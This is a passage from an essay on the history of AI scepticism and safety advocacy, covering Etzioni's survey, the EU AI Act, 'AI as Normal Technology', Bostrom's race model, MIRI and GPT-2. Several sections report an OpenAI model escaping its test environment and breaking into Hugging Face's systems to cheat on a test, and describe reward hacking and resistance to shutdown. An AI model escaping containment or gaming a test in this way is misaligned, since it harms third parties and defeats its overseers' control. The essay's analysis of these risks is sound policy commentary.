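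This is sound advice to critics, but it is too generous about their past arguments. Their complaints about energy, data and labour never depended on models being useless, but the octopus's failure with the bear, the sum that no pure language model could do and the Magic 8 ball were all claims about ability. Salvaggio also makes a claim about ability when he writes that it is mathematically impossible to eliminate made-up answers. He links to a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. Kalai and colleagues show why models trained to predict text will make some errors. They also say that a model can avoid making up an answer by admitting that it doesn't know, and that models make up so many answers partly because developers' tests reward guessing.

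## The argument that superintelligence is too distant to plan for

Bender and Marcus doubted what language models could do. Many AI researchers of the mid-2010s were milder sceptics, who accepted that machines might one day outthink people but thought this was so far off that governments had no need to prepare for it. They were responding to warnings from Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who reached a much larger audience.

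### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Colonists might one day die of pollution there, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. On 9 March 2016, the day AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol, Ng repeated the comparison at a conference, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016).

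Ng thought that evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. His evidence was that programs trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, still translated worse than people. He reasonably concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, but this gave him no basis for estimating how soon someone would find them. Two years later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, and tested it mainly on translation.

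His other claim, that nobody could usefully work on the problem yet, was already doubtful in 2016. That year the US government asked the public for advice on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, collected some of the replies in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed four topics that researchers could start on at once, including how to supervise a system when people can rarely check its work and how to build one that does not resist being switched off. X, Google's former research division, endorsed a similar list, which included the problem of a cleaning robot that covers up a mess because its designers reward it for a room that looks clean.

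Ng did worry that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he complained that year that hype about evil AI was hiding this more serious issue, an early version of the distraction argument.

### Etzioni's survey

In March 2016, AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, sent 193 of its fellows a one-question survey by Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports the percentage of respondents who gave each answer.

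| Answer | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported the result in an article whose headline declared that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, answered him in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that he had never asked about a threat. Bostrom had, in a survey of the most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. (Only 29 of the 100 replied, so this is weak evidence too.)

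Etzioni had argued that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and therefore not a threat. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Bostrom expected later dates than most of the experts he surveyed, and wrote that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Dafoe and Russell replied that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore climate change. They added that the figures from Etzioni's survey would also have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

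Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he maintained that data was needed. His 80 respondents have been right so far, since none expected superintelligence by March 2026 and it had not arrived. Experts in other surveys, however, have expected many AI milestones later than they came. Nobody can check the majority's answer before 2041. The survey also did not cover what to do in the meantime, which was the subject of the dispute.

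### The Stanford and White House reports

In September 2016 the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a Stanford project that plans to assess the field every few years, issued its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. In it, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), including Etzioni, found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind". In their summary for the project, they warned that a fearful public might slow AI down or drive it underground, which would also hold back work on making it safe.

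The panel's task was to imagine a typical North American city in 2030, so its reassurance covered only 14 years. Russell accepted there was no imminent threat. But he objected that the panel had dismissed people with long-term concerns as if there were no long-term risk either, according to *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, gotcha!'s repost of a news article from that year.

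A month later the Obama White House concluded that general AI, meaning AI at least as capable as a person across all mental tasks, was at least decades away. It wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued, more carefully than Ng had, that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with today's security, privacy and safety risks, and pay for research on the longer-term ones. In a footnote, it reported that expert estimates of when general AI would arrive ranged from 2030 to centuries away.

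This argument works only if the two sets of policies coincide, as they largely did in 2016. They differ on measures that are slow to build and hard to justify by present harms alone, such as a treaty, an inspectorate that can test the most powerful models, or protection against theft of the models. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, complained in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the low estimate of AI's impact had already weakened the recommendations on transparency. MIRI was happier and called the result "very promising", because the government had at least recommended long-term research.

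The sceptics who wrote to the White House drew different conclusions. The US Chamber of Commerce said that fears of rogue AI assumed machines could become sentient, but Bostrom's argument does not require sentience. AAAI wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence and that false fears should not curtail research. It also wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and asked the government to consider limiting how fast and how widely machines may make decisions in some settings.

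### Warning time and preparation time

Obama told the magazine *Wired* that if general AI took decades, our children or grandchildren would be "able to see it coming and figure it out". Suppose that w is the time between the first clear sign of superintelligence and its arrival, and p is the time people need to prepare. Waiting for the sign is safe only if

w ≥ p

An estimate that superintelligence is decades away doesn't establish how much warning there will be or how long preparation will take. A technology can be 50 years off and still give three years' warning, which is too little if preparation takes ten. Experts can also misjudge how close a breakthrough is. Dafoe and Russell recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within 24 hours.

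Safety campaigners had made this case before Ng's interview. Two of them wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that they expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They still wanted work to start because they thought the research and international coordination would take several decades.

A good objection to starting early is that research on how to control a design nobody ends up building may be worth little. The objection applies less to training officials, setting up a system for reporting accidents or agreeing who is liable, since these are useful for almost any kind of AI.

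The White House had asked researchers what signs would show that general AI was approaching. Some named success at broad, loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that could do all the housework. Others named a single method that replaced several specialised ones, or transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new problems. By 2020 GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples, and by 2024 GPT-4o handled text, speech and pictures in one network. Two of the three signs had therefore largely appeared within eight years, though no robot does all the housework yet.

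The American government responded in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union shows how long preparation can take even without such a reversal. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that regulated AI systems according to the purpose their makers intended. A program that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk and face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. The draft had no rules for models without a particular purpose, even though GPT-3, one such model, had been released nearly a year earlier.

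The drafters were following EU product safety law and did not appeal to any forecast about superintelligence. But their method relied on an assumption about AI capabilities, that each system does one job which its maker can name in advance. This was true of most AI products in 2021.

In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, asked the Commission to also cover general-purpose systems. It argued that a flaw in such a system would spread to every product built on it, and that the small companies building those products could not fix it. In November Slovenia, which then chaired the negotiations among EU governments, added general-purpose AI to the draft, mainly to exempt it. France proposed real obligations in May 2022. The governments' joint position extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the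 details for later. Ministers adopted it on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but diplomats had settled the text in November.

The opponents included the American government, which told European officials that such duties would be burdensome and sometimes technically impossible. Microsoft and Google wanted responsibility to rest with whoever put a model to a risky use. *Time* later revealed that OpenAI had argued to EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. They all located the danger in how a model is used rather than in the model itself, an argument that did not depend on powerful AI being far away.

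ChatGPT made that position harder to defend. In April 2023 more than 50 experts and organisations, including Timnit Gebru and the AI Now Institute, urged legislators not to exempt general-purpose AI. In June the European Parliament voted to impose duties on its developers. In November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December.

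The final law covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Developers must document these models, summarise their training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above a certain amount of training compute, must also test for dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. The law's preamble mentions models that copy themselves and models that people fail to control. Nothing like this appeared in the 2021 draft.

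These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or take it off the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

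From proposal to enforcement took 63 months. METR's time horizon was doubling about every seven months for most of that period, so even at that pace the length of task that AI could handle would have grown by a factor of

2^(63/7) = 2⁹ = 512

and progress has since sped up. The early campaign for general-purpose rules probably did not decide the outcome, since Parliament was still working on its position when ChatGPT appeared and could hardly have ignored it. It did mean that legislators had a draft to argue over, when otherwise they might have started from nothing in 2023.

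### Doubt as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, asked whether doubt about superintelligence could be used the way tobacco companies had used doubt about the link between smoking and cancer. From the 1950s these companies spread the idea that the science was unsettled and that governments therefore had no grounds to regulate. Fossil fuel interests later did the same with climate change. Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which is meant to improve understanding, from politicised scepticism, which is meant to serve another purpose, such as avoiding regulation. The two are hard to tell apart because a lobbyist can use the same arguments as an honest sceptic.

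Baum thought the tactic could work even better for AI than it had for tobacco. The people who know most about AI are also the people who would build it, as if tobacco growers had done the research on cancer. Many of them had been sceptical since the "AI winters", when grand promises failed and funders withdrew, so companies would not need to pay anyone to express doubt. Nobody can test a superintelligence that does not exist, whereas a laboratory can demonstrate how carbon dioxide traps heat. Companies such as Facebook and Google also have unusual influence over what the public reads.

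He found only hints of politicised scepticism at the time. Sceptics were not paying for advertising campaigns, and of 45 projects that aimed at general AI, only two dismissed the risks. He mentioned sceptical remarks by Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, but did not claim to know their motives. He also did not take a side on whether the sceptics were right.

Events in August 2025 came closest to his pattern. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that forecasts of a rapid take-off had been wrong, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent general AI a harmful distraction. At the time, the administration was trying to stop American states from regulating AI. But both men may simply have believed what they wrote, as many others did that month. Narayanan and Kapoor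 also doubted that superintelligence was near, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) they questioned how good people's evidence could be if one product update changed their view of AI's future.

By September 2026 Trump was arguing from the opposite belief. Sinha reports in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026) that he told the UN General Assembly that AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever won it would win. A government that wants to move fast can justify doing so with either belief in superintelligence or doubt about it.

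Most of the leading AI companies have also behaved unlike tobacco companies by predicting superintelligence themselves. In 2018 doubting superintelligence looked profitable, because regulation threatened existing products. By 2025 investors were paying for the promise of superintelligence, and a company that questioned it would have undermined its own fundraising. That August, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million to fight strict AI laws, but the fund's main argument was that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American innovation.

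Baum had also considered that companies might voice concern to look responsible, as polluters advertise their green credentials. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes something similar. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to Congress in 2023, he proposed licences for future systems, said they were not meant for what the models of the time could do, and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. The commitments AI companies made to the White House that summer applied only to models more powerful than any on the market. O'Shaughnessy's complaint about the effect of such talk was reasonable, whatever Altman's motives were.

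There is also no good reason to treat sceptics as a group as insincere. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compares doubt about AI risk with scepticism about climate science, which delayed policy. But climate sceptics reject a view that nearly all specialists accept, while prominent AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from roughly zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). Salvaggio, who later conceded that AI was advancing, is a good example of an honest sceptic. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025), he called the evidence for general AI "flimsy" and the people who feared it well-meaning. He wanted stricter rules for companies and thought regulators should examine how a product's design causes harm, as they once did with unsafe cars.

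### AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor offered the fullest alternative to planning around superintelligence. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They expect people to stay in control of AI as its effects spread over decades.

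The argument depends on separating three things that happen at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into applications, such as an editor that helps people write code. Then people and organisations adopt the applications and slowly change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and production lines around electricity.

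Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. "AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the developer's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions sometimes repeated what the doctor already suspected. Even where mistakes do little harm, many people use AI only a little. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

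The time before a new method changes the economy is then roughly

T = T(method) + T(application) + T(adoption)

Suppose research takes two years, product development five and the remaining stage 25, for a total of 32. If AI made research and product development twice as fast, the total would fall only to 28.5 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. They argue that people can limit a system's power, however intelligent it is, by restricting what it has access to, monitoring it and keeping a way to stop it. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

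They want to make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They doubt that developers can make a model refuse all harmful requests, because the harm often depends on context the model cannot see. A persuasive email may be advertising or the start of a fraud. The better defence is often in the email system, the bank or the software an attacker is targeting. They support measures that help under a wide range of forecasts, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies, which they think would be hard to enforce, concentrate power, and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed. A review on the legal website Jotwell notes that none of this counts against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

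The critic oliviahelens accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the labour market will probably still be recognisable in 2035, but objects that gradual effects do not make AI similar to earlier technologies. A related post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, argues that if *AI as Normal Technology* predicts machines that can eventually do most human work, "normal" is the wrong word even if the change takes decades.

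A more practical problem is that harm may not have to wait for adoption. A hospital can't benefit from AI until its committees have approved it, but an attacker needs only a capable model and a target. In summer 2026 an OpenAI model in a hacking test got out of its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test. This didn't require any organisation to change how it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that this is why defenders need resilience, and that defenders can use the same models to find and fix the flaws first. That is a good answer if defenders adopt AI as fast as attackers do, but Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory gives reasons to doubt that they will.

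### The 2026 updates

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework was correct "unless and until" something broke the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He took that possibility seriously, but did not believe that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. In November he and Kapoor founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani to study recursive self-improvement and the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that institutions need "serious reforms" and that resilience, the most neglected defence, must become central.

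Evidence from 2026 supports the distinction between capability and its effects. A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, yet the best models did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The historian Lee Vinsel told colleagues in November that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable" (Vinsel, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). This is one observer's impression, but it matches what the theory predicts.

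The theory is weakest inside the AI companies, where the people who invent the models are also the first to use them, so a new method can pass into daily work within weeks. METR's finding that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research comes from this setting, and it gives some evidence for the exception Narayanan named in July. It does not show that runaway progress will follow, and the results of faster research still have to pass through the slower stages before they change how a hospital works.

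### Sceptics who want intervention

People who believe superintelligence is remote no longer reliably oppose regulation. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026), the Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan argues against a treaty to ban superintelligence because, he says, nobody can ban what does not exist or define where it begins. He still wants a regulator with the expertise to test and approve the most powerful systems.

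His reasons for calm are less convincing than his policy. He argues that self-improvement must reach a limit, just as a web browser can never fetch a page before the user asks for it. He is right, but the limit could be far above human ability. He also points out that the OpenAI model, once free, developed no goals of its own and went back to finish its task. But safety campaigners had not predicted that it would develop its own goals. They worried, as Dafoe and Russell put it in 2016, that a powerful system would pursue the objective people gave it in ways they did not foresee. The model did this on a small scale when it broke into another company to pass a test.

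In September 2026, after Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI could kill billions of people, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport published *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, that larger language models will fall far short, and that recursive self-improvement is a story Silicon Valley has told since the 1960s. But he thinks that people who believe they are racing for humanity's future become careless about the damage they do. He blames this carelessness for the Hugging Face break-in, which he compares to releasing experimental driverless cars onto a motorway. He now wants outside intervention.

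Newport's technical claims are the weak part of his argument. He dismissed self-improvement as a rhetorical device, but two months later METR reported that AI was already speeding up AI research. One reader replied that models had scored at most 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning benchmark, early in the year and had solved it by September. But Newport's demand does not depend on those claims, because the companies are running reckless experiments for nothing if superintelligence is impossible, and their recklessness is worse if it is possible. The Obama White House had also argued that its policy was right either way, but it used the argument to leave superintelligence out of current policy, while Newport uses it to call for action.

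Williams tries to describe a defensible scepticism after the events of 2026. His "responsible" sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, does not call today's models parrots or predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall, and does not assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. Such a sceptic still doubts that superintelligence will arrive within a few years. One reason he gives is that predictions of enormous, sudden change usually fail, so they need unusually strong evidence. He counts Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the responsible sceptics. But in 2018 Baum had found Pinker's reasoning on the subject flawed and wondered whether Pinker was fitting AI into a larger story about human progress, so even careful observers can disagree about which kind of sceptic someone is.

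Williams admits that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive. A sceptic must therefore accept that people who expect superintelligence soon might be right, and Williams thinks this should weigh heavily in public decisions. The general argument about sudden change gives a reason to think that a transformation within three years is unlikely, but it provides little evidence about the next twenty, and the EU needed more than five years to write and begin enforcing one law.

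## Safety advocacy before ChatGPT

Most safety campaigners of the 2010s expected AI to become extremely powerful, and few people believed them. Musk and Hawking made headlines with their warnings, but most campaigners concentrated on the researchers, donors and company founders whose decisions would matter most, rather than trying to build a public movement. They worked through books, private conferences, research grants and jobs inside AI laboratories.

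### Bostrom's plan

Bostrom (2014) set out the safety advocates' case in *Superintelligence* without making a firm forecast. He thought it "somewhat likely" that machines would surpass human intelligence this century. He reasoned that people dominate gorillas because of a modest advantage in intelligence, so a machine with a larger advantage could dominate people. Its makers would get only one chance to give it acceptable goals, because a machine with bad goals would stop them from changing it. His argument therefore assumes that superintelligence is possible and might arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

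The book became a bestseller, and Bill Gates recommended it. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) credits it more than any other book with turning worries about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". Yet in the last chapter, Bostrom asks almost nothing of the general reader. He wanted more analysis of the problem, a network of well-informed donors, and recruits who cared about safety, even if choosing them carefully slowed technical work at first. He asked AI researchers to promise that they would take more precautions as superintelligence came closer. He also suggested that companies promise to share profits above a very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. The promise would cost a company almost nothing, since hardly any expected to earn that much.

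### Why they avoided publicity

Bostrom feared a race. In a simple version of his model, each team has a score:

score = c − s

Here c is the team's capability and s, between 0 and 1, is how much it invests in safety. The team with the highest score builds the first superintelligence, and s is also the chance that the machine is safe. Suppose two teams are equally capable and each wants only to win safely. If both choose s = 0.8, each has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of winning safely. If one team cuts s to 0.79, it is certain to win, so its chance of winning safely rises to 0.79. The other team then cuts to 0.78, and so on down to zero. A team with a big lead can be more cautious. More competitors make the race more dangerous, and in Bostrom's model so does knowing how well the others are doing.

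A race can start even if there is no rival. Bostrom pointed out that the Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed Germany was close to having one. A campaign that told governments how much power superintelligence would bring might start a race in the same way. He worried that even formal international cooperation could speed up the research it was supposed to make safe.

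Campaigners also needed the cooperation of AI developers. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Fitch a few years after the book, Bostrom feared that developers who felt "painted as villains" would unite in denying any risk. He wanted developers and safety researchers to become a single community.

This patient approach looked sensible to people who believed there was plenty of time. Most AI researchers at a 2015 conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to Pressenza. A field that starts with 50 researchers and grows by 30% a year has about 9,500 after 20 years but only about 190 after five, so recruitment is a poor plan if only five years remain. MIRI reversed its priorities when it came to expect less time. It reported in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had made public communication and policy its top priority because it doubted that researchers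 would solve the problem in time.

The quiet strategy relied on the goodwill of a few donors and companies. If those companies changed their minds, safety campaigners would have no large group of voters to turn to.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The strategy had its first big success in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers, economists, lawyers and safety campaigners to a hotel in Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes a meeting with no journalists, where nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. The organisers announced the meeting only afterwards. Bostrom and Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and the guests included Ilya Sutskever and all three founders of DeepMind.

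The open letter that followed was mild enough for almost anyone to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) says that AI has great potential benefits and possible pitfalls, and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, and calls for research rather than regulation. Etzioni signed it, a year before his survey, and so did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who was also sceptical of the warnings. More than 8,000 people eventually signed.

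An attached research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), covered near-term topics including job losses, privacy, legal liability and computer security. For the long term, it compared safety research to home insurance. Homeowners buy insurance even though a fire is unlikely, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thought that a small but real chance of superhuman AI likewise justified a modest investment. This reasoning supports funding research, but it would not justify an expensive measure such as stopping AI development, for which the probability matters much more.

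Four days after the letter appeared, Musk promised $10 million for research grants, Stop Killer Robots reported. That summer the institute divided about $7 million among 37 research teams. The letter had helped make safety a respectable subject for computer scientists. It also left unclear how much its signatories agreed, since someone worried about faulty driverless cars could sign alongside someone worried about extinction. That July, the institute organised a letter against autonomous weapons with a much more specific demand.

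### The Asilomar principles

Two years later the Future of Life Institute sought agreement on what AI developers should do. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains that the organisers collected existing proposals, surveyed the guests before the conference in California, and had small groups rewrite the drafts. They kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, told Gizmodo Australia that he wanted the process to draw on developers' expert knowledge.

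The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover topics from privacy and legal transparency to superintelligence. They state that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that AI that improves itself should be subject to strict controls. One principle directly addresses the dispute over AI capabilities, stating that because researchers disagreed, they should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".

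That wording let people with opposite expectations sign. According to the Future of Life Institute's account of the meeting, Roman Yampolskiy thought researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible, and prepare for that. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that strong assumptions were unscientific, but he disliked the suggestion that superhuman AI was close and feared that it would distract from unemployment and terrorism.

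The Asilomar principles won 90% agreement by being vague. They did not define cutting corners, or specify who would check for it and what would happen to a company that did it. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) called the demands for transparency "much too narrow" because they mostly applied after AI had caused harm or when a court used it. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but this did not oblige anyone to follow them, and the leading companies still raced each other after ChatGPT.

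### MIRI's bet on mathematics

MIRI worked on the control problem. Yudkowsky had co-founded it in 2000 under another name to build superhuman AI quickly, because he thought greater intelligence would bring better morals, but he changed his mind within a few years. From 2013 MIRI focused on the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should behave, hoping that engineers could later design a safe system from a theory they understood.

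One problem concerned a program that plans to replace itself with a smarter version. It cannot check every future decision of its successor, so it would like to rely on a general rule that whatever the successor proves to be safe is safe. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 gets in the way. For any sufficiently powerful system of proof T and statement P:

if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P

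If T could prove the rule for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones. A program using T can safely rely on a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but each generation would then need a weaker system than the last.

In 2016 MIRI's researchers published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, such as a claim about a distant digit of π. It treats the probabilities as prices in an imaginary market and adjusts them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. This was an advance in theory, but the method needs far too much computing time for practical use.

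In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to a new, mostly secret programme that involved more engineering. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported "limited progress" and quoted its executive director, Nate Soares, as saying that the new directions had "largely failed". He was not referring to MIRI's older mathematical research, which continued. But in mid-2024 the mathematicians left to work independently, and MIRI explained that its leaders no longer expected such research to produce important results in the time available.

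The bet failed mainly because a different kind of AI arrived. Nobody designs a large language model's reasoning from a theory, so there was no place to apply the mathematics. One of MIRI's questions has lasted better. In 2015 its researchers and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford asked how to build a system that does not resist being corrected or switched off, and developers now test their models for such resistance.

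### The AI they expected and the AI that came

Safety campaigners were right that AI would become a serious political issue and that machines would soon do much more than most experts expected. Russell and colleagues also correctly predicted that people would probably use AI in cyberattacks. They described a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dirt, so it empties its bag and collects the same dirt again. An OpenAI model later failed in a similar way, on a larger scale, when it broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test.

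Bostrom saw that faster computers might favour brute-force methods that their makers did not understand, and that such systems could be harder to control. This description fits large neural networks fairly well. But he devoted much more of the book to other possibilities, including computer copies of human brains and a small program that rewrites itself until it is superintelligent. He imagined that an international project might have to isolate its scientists. Instead, companies improved their models in public, year after year, and sold them to anyone who would pay. In *Superintelligence 28*, from a 2015 online reading group on the book, the policy researcher Miles Brundage noted that a secretive international project made less sense if building AI turned out to be "a long and incremental slog".

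The biggest surprise was that language models learn what people mean by an idea such as happiness from text, long before they are powerful enough to be dangerous. Bostrom had devoted a chapter to the difficulty of getting such an idea into a machine. Users can also give the models instructions in ordinary English. This removes much of the difficulty as Bostrom's readers commonly understood it, but not all of it, because knowing what people want is different from wanting to do it. Bostrom made that distinction to Fitch, using the example of psychopaths, who may read other people's feelings well and use that to manipulate them. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence that the distinction still matters, since the model could presumably have explained why its makers would object.

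### GPT-2

By 2019 people with these worries were deciding what an AI company should publish. On 14 February OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a news story or an essay for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse, so it published a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. The company said it was not sure this was the right decision and called it an experiment.

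Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a model too dangerous to release, and many researchers mocked the idea. LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work. She had a point, since journalists had tried the full model while most scientists could not check the claims about it.

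OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. Also in August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI published the original in November and said it had found "no strong evidence of misuse", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

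The critics were therefore right about GPT-2, though OpenAI's list of dangers was a better guide to later models. By the end of 2023, NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had found hundreds of sites filled with unreliable AI-written articles. OpenAI had by then stopped publishing its best models and sold access to them instead, which let it block abusive users and also protected its business.

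Delaying a model's release does most good when defenders can use the time to fix something. They had little to fix when OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, because people's willingness to believe fake stories can't be fixed the way software flaws can. In April 2026 Anthropic, several of whose founders had worked at OpenAI when it announced GPT-2, gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected companies and software maintainers. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used programs, and the restriction gave these organisations time to repair them.

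Such a head start doesn't last long. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, many of them with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access, according to CyberScoop. The centre added that the attacks were not new in kind and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. OpenAI was right in 2019 that developers would need practice at holding models back, but there was little reason to hold back the model it chose.

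### Did the campaigners speed AI up?

The most serious objection to this advocacy is that it helped create the companies now racing to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind's founders meet their first major investor, Peter Thiel, in 2010. In February 2015 Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's book on his blog. That May he wrote to Musk that nobody could stop AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google built it first. They founded OpenAI in December with Sutskever and others. Open Philanthropy, which funds much AI safety research, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had helped fund the Puerto Rico conference, led its $124 million first investment round.

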